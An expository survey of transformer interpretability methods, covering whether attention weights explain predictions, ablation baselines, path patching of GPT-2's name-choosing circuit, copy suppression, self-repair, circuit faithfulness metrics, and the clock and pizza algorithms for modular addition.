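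Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights can produce almost the same prediction, though the prediction should change if the weights explain it. They kept the rest of the trained model fixed and searched, for each text, for the most different weights that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste", but moving that weight to "was" gave the same confident negative verdict. They found such alternatives for a large share of texts in most datasets. The diabetes dataset was an exception, probably because a few telling words settle the diagnosis.

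Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters trained with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights directly, separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights unsurprisingly lead to the same output, but no one had shown that a trained model could produce the alternative weights.

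Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention by retraining the LSTM with equal weights on every word. On news topics, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they dropped that dataset as uninformative. They also trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed a good deal between these models, which makes a large difference between real and artificial weights less striking.

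In their main experiment, they trained an adversary, a second LSTM rewarded for matching the first model's predictions while attending differently, with one set of parameters for all texts. They measured the distance between the two models' attention on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. On IMDb, an adversary at an average distance of 0.615 scored 0.905, as good as the original model's 0.902. On the diabetes task, an adversary at a distance of 0.646 scored 0.690, against 0.775 for the original. Whether a model can reach the same predictions with very different attention therefore depends on the task.

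They then gave the weights from both kinds of LSTM to a simple model that processes each word without its context. This table gives the F1 scores, including those for two further tasks: judging single sentences from film reviews, and telling chronic from acute anaemia.

| Task | LSTM, own weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
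|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

Compared with equal weights, the ordinary LSTM's weights helped the simple model on every task. The adversary's weights harmed it on both film-review tasks and helped it on the two medical ones, though on diabetes they helped much less than the ordinary weights did. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary weights contain real information about which words matter. This seems right for the task, but it does not show that the LSTM relied on those weights, since the IMDb adversary classified the reviews just as well with very different ones.

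After this exchange, the claim that attention weights are arbitrary no longer holds, but the finding that they agree poorly with other measures of importance in recurrent models still does. Both sides accept that very different weights can sometimes support the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends largely on whether an explanation must be faithful to the model's computation or only plausible to a human reader. For example, the word "waste" is a plausible reason for a negative verdict whether or not the model used it.

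In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, and left aside how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. Yet in their main model, which attends over the sentences of a document, removing the largest weight left the predicted class unchanged for at least 84% of documents in every dataset. They then removed weights one after another until the class changed. In every model with a context-processing encoder, removing weights in order of gradient was the faster way to change the class at least 1.6 times as often as removing them in order of size.

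Researchers can also train a model so that its attention weights mislead. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a method by Pruthi and colleagues that lowers the weights on chosen words while the model demonstrably still uses them. A plot of such a model's attention would not show that its predictions depend on those words.

Bastings and Filippova argue that the dispute had confused two aims. A developer who wants to know which words led to a prediction should use a saliency method, because saliency methods usually follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight reflects one step in the middle. They regard studying attention's role inside a model as a separate and legitimate aim. Clark and colleagues had defended their own work similarly. They wanted to find out what BERT had learned, and a head that tracks direct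 objects would be a discovery even if some later task didn't use it.

Because of this distinction, most of the criticism does not apply to the BERT results. However, they support only claims about what a head has learned to attend to, which are weaker than claims about what the head is for.

### Why a large weight need not mean a large influence

The attention weight on a position can differ from that position's influence on the prediction for three reasons. The first is that the vectors the head adds up vary in size. The head's value and output matrices transform each position's vector, and the head multiplies the result by the attention weight. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) propose measuring the length, or norm, of this product instead of the weight alone.

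Suppose a head gives three positions weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their transformed vectors are (0.1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 4). Multiplying each vector by its weight gives (0.07, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), with norms of 0.07, 0.2 and 0.5. The positions' contributions therefore rank in the reverse order of their attention weights.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that separator tokens in BERT often have very large attention weights but very short vectors, so they contribute little. Common words also contribute less than rare ones, but this does not show in the weights. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the norm (length) of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention in a German-to-English translation model to work out which German word each English word translated. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights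 and 25.0% with norms.

Norms do not measure influence either, because they leave out direction. If the second vector in the example were (0, −2), its product would be (0, −0.4), which would cancel the second entry of the third product. Both products would have sizeable norms, but the head's output would be (0.37, 0).

A second difficulty is that the vector at a position may contain information from many other words. An LSTM's vector for "waste" may reflect the entire review, so a weight on that position is not a weight on the word itself. Serrano and Smith tested this by varying how much context reached each vector before the attention layer. With a recurrent encoder, models that attended over words often kept their original prediction until most of the attention weights had been removed. When each vector could draw on only two neighbours to either side, far fewer removals were needed to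 change the prediction, and with no context, fewer still. In the models with no context, attention ranked importance about as well as gradients did, or better. Bastings and Filippova report a related result by Mohankumar and colleagues, who trained LSTMs to keep the vectors at different positions distinct. Erasing vectors according to their attention weights then changed the models' decisions more easily.

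Finally, what a head writes may have no effect later on. Suppose the head in the example adds (0.37, 0.6) to two dimensions of the residual stream. If every later component reads only the first dimension, the 0.6, which came entirely from the second and third positions, has no effect. A later head could also cancel it by writing −0.6 to the second dimension. In either case, the first head's weights and norms would stay the same, because they depend only on the computation up to that point.

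### From recurrent classifiers to current language models

The 2019 experiments do not transfer directly to the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. As *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes, both sides of the dispute relied mainly on experiments, so their results apply primarily to the models they tested. Those were mostly classifiers with one or two attention layers and a handful of possible outputs. A language model has thousands of heads and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It should be harder to change all its attention weights without affecting any of those probabilities, although it may well be easy to do so for a single head.

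Transformers also depend more on attention. The news classifier could do without it because the recurrent encoder had already moved information between words, but in a transformer only the attention heads do this. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues in which making the weights equal substantially damaged a translation model, while random weights barely affected text classifiers. Serrano and Smith say their own test would be too crude for language modelling, since almost any change might alter the most likely next token.

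The three reasons for separating weight from influence carry over to transformers much better. The transformed vectors in any standard transformer head can differ in length. Mixing is probably worse than in the LSTMs, because each layer of a deep transformer mixes the positions again. For example, one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had stored information about Zambia. The third reason also matters more in a deep model, because a head near the bottom of a large transformer has dozens of layers above it, while the LSTM classifiers had only a final layer or two after attention.

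Recent general works differ on how much attention weights can explain. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* still lists interpretability among the advantages of attention, though it claims only that the weights provide "some" interpretability. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat attention plots as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then test by intervening on heads. This is the better policy, but they overstate part of the case for it. They take Jain and Wallace's results to establish that several attention patterns can implement the same computation, which weights set by hand cannot establish. The adversarial models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained come closer, but only for some tasks and in an LSTM with one attention layer.

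### What a pattern can say about purpose

Attention weights can be evidence about whether the attention mechanism as a whole is doing what it was designed to do. In a model that should have a causal mask, a weight above zero on a later token would mean the code has an error. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their translator's weights and found that words often lined up with their translations, which was some evidence that attention was working as intended. But a single trained head normally has no design purpose for its pattern to match.

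The weights of a finished model provide very little evidence about selected effects. The BERT heads show that training can produce a head that tracks direct objects, but not that training strengthened the head because this tracking improved the model's predictions. Clark and colleagues call such syntactic behaviour a by-product of training on unlabelled text, which leaves open whether it helped BERT fill in masked words or accompanied something else that did.

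An attention pattern found on Wikipedia paragraphs may not hold on a clinic's notes, so it is weak evidence about a head's function in a model deployed there. Attention weights can also serve a function for the people who read them. Bastings and Filippova mention a study by Strout and colleagues in which people finished a task faster with the help of attention weights trained for that purpose. The weights helped these readers regardless of what the attention mechanism contributed to the model's predictions.

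Attention patterns are most informative about causal roles, where they can suggest a hypothesis and sometimes rule one out. A head's high accuracy on direct objects justifies testing whether it carries information between verbs and their objects, but does not show that the rest of the model uses that information. A weight near zero is often stronger evidence. If a head gives almost no weight to the verb whenever it processes an object, it cannot be copying much from the verb's position unless the transformed vector there is very large. Information about the verb may still reach the object through that head, however, if an earlier head has copied it to a position that does receive weight.

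## What removing or replacing a head's output shows

If a head seems to carry a name to the end of a sentence, a researcher can test this by changing the head's output and checking whether the prediction changes. Such experiments are much easier on a transformer than on a brain, because the researcher can record every activation (an internal value that the model computes for a given text), overwrite any of them and rerun the model as often as necessary. The hard part is choosing a replacement for the head's output, because the result depends on which replacement is used.

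### Ablation and the choice of baseline

Ablation removes a head's contribution and leaves the rest of the model running. The simplest version, zero ablation, replaces the head's output vector with zeros. Michel and colleagues tested BERT's 144 heads this way in 2019, and Kadem and Zheng report that most contributed very little to the tasks.

Zero is an arbitrary value, though. A head may write some constant vector on nearly every text, and later components may have learned to depend on it. Zeroing the head then disrupts those components for reasons unrelated to the text being tested. Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of texts, which keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes what varies. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other text, and researchers usually repeat it with many texts because single replacements give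 noisy results.

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of every name, adds another 2 for the correct name, and subtracts 1 for the other name in the sentence. In total, it adds 5 for "Mary" and 2 for "John". The table shows the results three ablations would give if nothing later in the model changed in response.

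| Replacement for the head's output | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Fall in "Mary" logit | Fall in gap between the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Average over sentences about other people | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Output on the same sentence with the two names swapped | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The head's effect on "Mary" is 5, 2 or 3, depending on the replacement. If the researcher measures the gap between the two names instead, zero and mean ablation agree, because the constant 3 raises both names equally. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Zero ablation measures the effect of the head's entire output, while mean ablation measures only the effect of how that output differs from the head's average output on similar sentences. The swap measures the effect of the head processing this sentence rather than its mirror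 image.

### Patching activations and paths

The swap in the last row is an example of activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a "clean" prompt and on a "corrupted" one that differs in some crucial respect, and saves the activations from both. The researcher then reruns the model on one of the prompts, replaces a chosen activation with the one saved from the other prompt, lets the later layers recompute, and compares the output with that of the unpatched run.

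Pasting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the right answer depends on the information at that point, while pasting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that information is enough to restore the right answer. A head can pass one test and fail the other. If two heads both carry the name and either one is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. If both heads are necessary, corrupting one makes the answer wrong, but restoring only one doesn't correct it.

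In ablation and activation patching, a change spreads to everything downstream. A head that raises the logit of "Mary" itself can therefore look the same as one that only supplies information to a later head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to tell these cases apart. To test whether head A directly affects the query of a later head B, the researcher takes five steps:

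1. Run the model on both prompts and save all the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with A's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean output. The feed-forward networks recompute as usual.
3. Save the query that B would have computed in that run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, overwriting only B's query with the saved one, and let everything after B recompute.
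5. Measure how far the prediction has moved.

Freezing the other heads blocks every path from head A to head B that passes through a third head. The same procedure measures A's direct effect on the logits when the target is the final residual stream instead of B.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues used these methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like the one about Mary and John with the name of the person who receives something. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. *Reading Task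 Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only about 80% accuracy on this task, presumably because it requires the correct name to have the highest logit of all tokens.

For their baseline, Wang and colleagues used sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". These sentences keep the grammar but have no repeated name, so nothing in them indicates which name should come next.

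Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching from each head to the logits, and found a few important heads in the last layers. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (head 6 in layer 9, and so on, counting from zero) sharply reduced the gap between the two names' logits. These heads give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. When names were passed through their OV circuits, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers.

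Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Path patching to the name movers' queries led to four heads in layers 7 and 8. When the researchers corrupted these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The four heads attend from the last token to the second "John" and write two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. The researchers separated the signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Position matters more than the name itself. The gap fell from 3.55 to 2.45 with random names but the original positions, and to −0.99 with the original names but inverted positions, so in the second case the model preferred "John".

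Tracing the signals further back completed a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Contribution in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and write its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and supply a similar position signal |
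| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 4 | Carry the signals to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly raise "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The induction heads show why we have to specify a capacity when we describe a head's causal role. They pass the usual test on repeated random tokens, which suggests that they should raise the logit of "went" after the second "John". Here they contribute by indicating where the first "John" was. A researcher who knew only that they were induction heads would have predicted their attention pattern but been wrong about their role.

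The circuit also leaves out much of the model. Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward networks in place when testing it, but when they removed all of these networks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues first tested whether the circuit is faithful, meaning that the average gap between the two names stays close to the whole model's when mean ablation is applied to every head outside the circuit. The gap was 3.56 for the whole model and 0.46 smaller for the circuit, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

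A smaller circuit with half as many heads was more faithful. It had 13 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and three others, and came within 0.1 of the full model. Faithfulness can't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses, because if a model had two copies of the same mechanism, either copy alone would seem to explain it fully.

Completeness is meant to catch this. If a researcher removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the model, F(C∖K) should stay close to F(M∖K) for every K. There are too many sets to try them all. Sets chosen at random and sets consisting of a whole class gave small differences for the 26-head circuit and larger ones for the 13-head circuit, which counts in favour of the larger circuit. But a search that built up K one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible found sets with a difference of up to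 3.09, or 87% of the full gap (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). Both circuits failed this search about equally badly.

The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is necessary. For each head, the researchers looked for a set K of other heads such that removing the head after removing K changed the gap. Every head passed with a change of at least 1% of the original gap. This standard is lenient because they could choose a different K for each head.

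Perhaps the best evidence came from testing a prediction on new sentences. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause made the model rank "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit. They also note that the S-inhibition heads attend to the extra "Mary", behavior their analysis does not cover.

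### A "negative" head on ordinary text

Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers. It attends to the correct name and makes the model less likely to predict it, which is a surprising result of training. Wang and colleagues guessed that the head helps by making the model's predictions less confident, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the same head on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. In one example, the text is "All's fair in love and", and earlier components predict that "love" will come again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In general, when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and suppresses it. In a sample of the completions that the head affected most,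 80% fitted this description.

The head's matrices also support it. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when its output is computed from that token alone. In the QK circuit, a query built from the prediction of a token matched that token's key better than any other in about 96% of cases.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues kept only what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these only the part that lowers that token's own logit. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 23.1% of that caused by mean ablation of the head, so by this measure the account explains 76.9% of the effect.

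That number also depends on the measure. The share was 82% when McDougall and colleagues used the head's average effect on the prediction penalty, but 45% when they counted the size of each change, so that gains and losses could not cancel. The same stripping also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though less than for 10.7, so zero is the wrong baseline for the 76.9%. Even so, researchers have explained few heads' behavior across so much ordinary text.

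The label "negative name mover" was accurate for the sentences on which Wang and colleagues tested head 10.7, but it was misleading about what the head does elsewhere. The head suppresses any token that the model is already predicting and that appeared earlier in the text, whether or not the token is a name or the correct answer. On the name task, that token is "Mary", which the name movers predict. On repeated random tokens, the same behaviour makes it look like an "anti-induction" head that opposes the continuation of repetitions. Over ordinary text, the head improves the model's predictions on average, although it makes them worse nearly as often as better.

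None of this explains why the head exists. McDougall and colleagues found that removing its direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which is consistent with the idea that the head hedges. But they consider that the head may have formed during training to correct crude copying by earlier heads, with better calibration as a side effect. They suggest testing these ideas on checkpoints saved during training. Until that is done, they have good evidence that the head plays a causal role, but only hypotheses about its selected effect.

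### When the rest of the model compensates

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit gap between the two names fell by only 5%. The backup heads, which had contributed little before, now raised the logit of "Mary". A researcher who looked only at the output might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

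The phenomenon is not limited to names or to GPT-2. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each attention layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and recompute everything after it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because ablation should also deprive later layers of information they need, which would make the total effect at least as large.

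McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two changes in later layers. A later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less when it was already smaller. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In several models, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes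 it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and the head supplied 0.5 of it, the remaining 9.5 might grow by 2% to 9.69. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard the figure as only a rough indication.

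Copy suppression accounts for another part of the self-repair. Once the name movers are removed, the residual stream predicts "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on the name task to the two negative heads. The backup heads work differently, by attending more to a name when the name movers have not already copied it.

A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a head does little in the intact model. Conversely, a large direct effect may overstate what a head achieves if later components always cancel most of it. Kadem and Zheng conclude more generally that a head's importance also depends on the rest of the model, since removing the head can have different effects when different parts are present.

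Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search for circuits, because it only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and a few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that partial repair will not hide them. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is incomplete, but weaker for narrow tasks, where repair can be almost total, as it was for the name movers. Comparing direct with total effects, or ablating the name movers and their backups together, would have revealed the problem in that case.

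### Whether backup heads are for backing up

The name "backup name mover" suggests a component that is there to take over if another fails. On a selected-effects account, backing up is these heads' function only if it helped the model during training.

Wang and colleagues proposed a history of this kind. GPT-2's developers used dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the rest learns not to rely on them too heavily. Heads that compensated for missing parts would then have lowered the penalty, and backing up could be their function in the full sense. McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a model trained without dropout, and they say this disproves the explanation. That seems too strong, because self-repair can arise without dropout even if dropout contributed to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that gradient descent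 occasionally breaks components and so creates a kind of natural dropout.

Rushing and Nanda's evidence points to a less purposeful explanation. On more varied text, the backup heads move names even when the name movers are intact. On the original task, they also start moving names if given the residual stream that the name movers receive. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both kinds of head respond to a sign in the stream that a name still needs moving, and that the name movers usually remove this sign because they come first. Many layers would then do similar work, each improving on the prediction so far. They don't think this holds for every head, and mention that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired this way.

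If they are right, the function of these heads is to move names, and compensating for lost name movers is a by-product. Similarly, after someone donates a kidney, the other one grows and filters more blood, but filtering blood was already its function.

The causal-role account is more permissive. If we want to explain GPT-2's capacity to predict "Mary" after losing three heads, these heads contribute by backing up the lost ones. An intact model never exercises that capacity, but it might matter to a company that deleted the name movers to make the model cheaper to run. The remaining heads' deployment function would then be moving names rather than backing up, because the heads they had backed up would be gone.

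### How much a faithfulness score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices a researcher makes when testing a circuit: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to substitute, which token positions to change, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

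Miller and colleagues then retested the name circuit. The original score was 87%, but other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below zero. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions in the circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. They find it worrying that the version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with specific connections at specific positions, typically scored well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the whole model does.

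The score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has gaps of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps first and then dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower score on the real data too. An average can also hide poor matches on single prompts. For the real circuit, the middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

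Even when the correct algorithm is known, which connections seem to belong to a circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a written program rather than trained. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves that information unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection seem essential. Earlier researchers had judged three automatic search methods imperfect on this model because the methods used resample ablation while the answer key was based on zero ablation. With a matching answer key, all three found the circuit perfectly.

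Some of this variation is harmless because different ablations suit different questions. Miller and colleagues point out that zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted and asks how the model chooses between the names. But the score also rose with the number of sentences in the reference set, which is harder to excuse because adding sentences doesn't change the researcher's question.

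A common standard can reduce that second kind of variation. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, *MIB* (2025), fixes the models, tasks, corrupted inputs and scoring, so that different ways of finding circuits are tested under the same conditions. Their results differed clearly, and methods that estimate each component's contribution or learn which components to switch off did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Entrants submitted circuits of several sizes and were scored on faithfulness across all of them, so the result depends less on where a researcher draws the circuit's boundary. Combining several methods worked well, and so did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

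These benchmarks make scores comparable by fixing the baseline, but they cannot show that the baseline is the right one for a given question. They also test only how well a method locates a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that explaining what the components do still depends largely on human analysis and has received much less systematic testing, and it proposes a benchmark for that step. This gap is more important for claims about what heads are for. A method could get a perfect score for identifying the name circuit, including head 10.7, and still leave that head labelled as one that works against correct names.

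Interventions can establish a head's causal role only for a particular task, set of inputs and baseline. "Head 9.9 moves names" is shorthand for something like "on Wang and colleagues' templates, head 9.9 raises the logit of the unrepeated name by more than it would on sentences with three different names." A claim about the head's role in other text, such as a clinic's letters, would need a separate experiment and baseline.

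## What fully dissected small models show

The experiments on GPT-2 small changed the outputs of certain heads and recorded the effect, but left most of the model's parameters unexamined. In a model with only one or two layers, a researcher can examine all of them. If disagreements about what attention is doing come only from seeing too little of the model, they should disappear at this size, and some of them do.

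### Reading a head's rule from its matrices

The easiest case is a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward networks. When its heads act, the residual stream at each position holds only the embedding of the token there (leaving aside position information and rescaling), and whatever a head writes goes straight to the unembedding matrix. Elhage and colleagues could therefore multiply out all the matrices along the route. This gives two tables for each head, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. If W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix, they are:

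attention table = W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ

output table = W_E W_V W_O W_U

Each entry in the attention table is the score, before scaling, that one token gives to an earlier token. Each entry in the output table is the amount the head would add to one token's logit if it attended only to another token.

Suppose a model has three tokens and a residual stream with two dimensions. The embeddings are (1, 0) for "Mary", (0.6, 0.8) for "John" and (0, −1) for "store", and the unembedding matrix uses the same three vectors. A head's value and output matrices together double their input. If the head attends to "John", it writes (1.2, 1.6), and the dot products of this vector with the unembedding vectors for "Mary", "John" and "store" are 1.2, 2 and −1.6. The same calculation gives the results when the head attends to "Mary" or "store".

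| Token attended to | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Added to "store" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| "John" | 1.2 | 2 | −1.6 |
| "store" | 0 | −1.6 | 2 |

The largest number in each row is on the diagonal, so the head most strongly boosts whichever token it attends to, as a copying head does. It also boosts "John" when it attends to "Mary", because the two embeddings point in similar directions. Real heads have the same problem, since a head with 64 dimensions cannot give 50,000 tokens fully separate directions.

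For a one-layer model, the full tables and the position information determine what the head does on any text. A table for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers use summaries such as Wang and colleagues' top-five count for the name movers. "Copying" is a summary of the output table, and it is a good one if the diagonal dominates.

The method soon becomes impractical in deeper models. In a model with two attention layers of 12 heads each, information can pass through one of the 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer. That gives 13 × 13 = 169 routes, each with its own output table. With 12 such layers, there are about 23 trillion routes. Feed-forward networks add another difficulty because they are not linear, so no product of matrices can represent them.

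### Two ways to add on a clock

Even a one-layer transformer can be hard to interpret if it has a feed-forward network, but a simple task makes it easier. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. A 12-hour clock adds modulo 12 in the same way, so three hours after 10 is 1.

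"The Clock and the Pizza" compares two one-layer networks in detail. One has ordinary attention, and the other has attention fixed so that both numbers always receive the same weight. Both networks learned to add correctly, and both spaced the embeddings of the 59 numbers evenly around several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each circle.

The network with ordinary attention used a method that Nanda and colleagues had already found in similar models. This method, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm, treats each number as an angle and adds the two angles, much as a person moves the hand of a clock. Since the network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, it has to use the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which requires multiplying values that depend on one number by values that depend on the other. Attention makes such products possible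 because a head multiplies each value vector by a weight that can depend on another position's content.

The network with fixed attention used the "pizza" algorithm. It finds the point halfway between the two numbers on a circle and works out which slice contains that point. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2. The numbers 10 and 6 also make 4, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Every pair that makes 4 has its midpoint on the line from 2 to 8, so the answer "4" corresponds to two opposite slices centred on that line. To treat both ends of the line alike, the network needs absolute values, which a feed-forward network can easily compute.

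The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the dial whatever their sum. On a clock, 11 and 5 make 4, 12 and 6 make 6, and 1 and 7 make 8, but all three pairs have the same midpoint. No two of the network's 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be neighbours on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right.

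This weakness is also how they told the algorithms apart. For a candidate answer c, with w for the angle between successive numbers, the two methods predict these logits on a single circle:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the 12-hour dial, it is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.5 for 12 and 4, and 0 for 11 and 5. A pizza network should therefore give the correct answer a lower logit when the two numbers are farther apart on the circle, while a clock network should not. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score they call distance irrelevance, which is near 0 if the distance between the inputs accounts for most of the variation in that logit.

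They also compared how the logits respond to a small change in each number's embedding. If only the midpoint matters, moving either embedding has the same effect. If the network multiplies the two together, the effect of moving one depends on where the other is, so the two effects usually differ.

| Measure | Ordinary attention (clock) | Fixed attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
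| Similarity of response to the two inputs | 33.36% | 99.37% |

For the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits on each isolated circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula could have accepted 75% as a rough fit and attributed the rest to noise.

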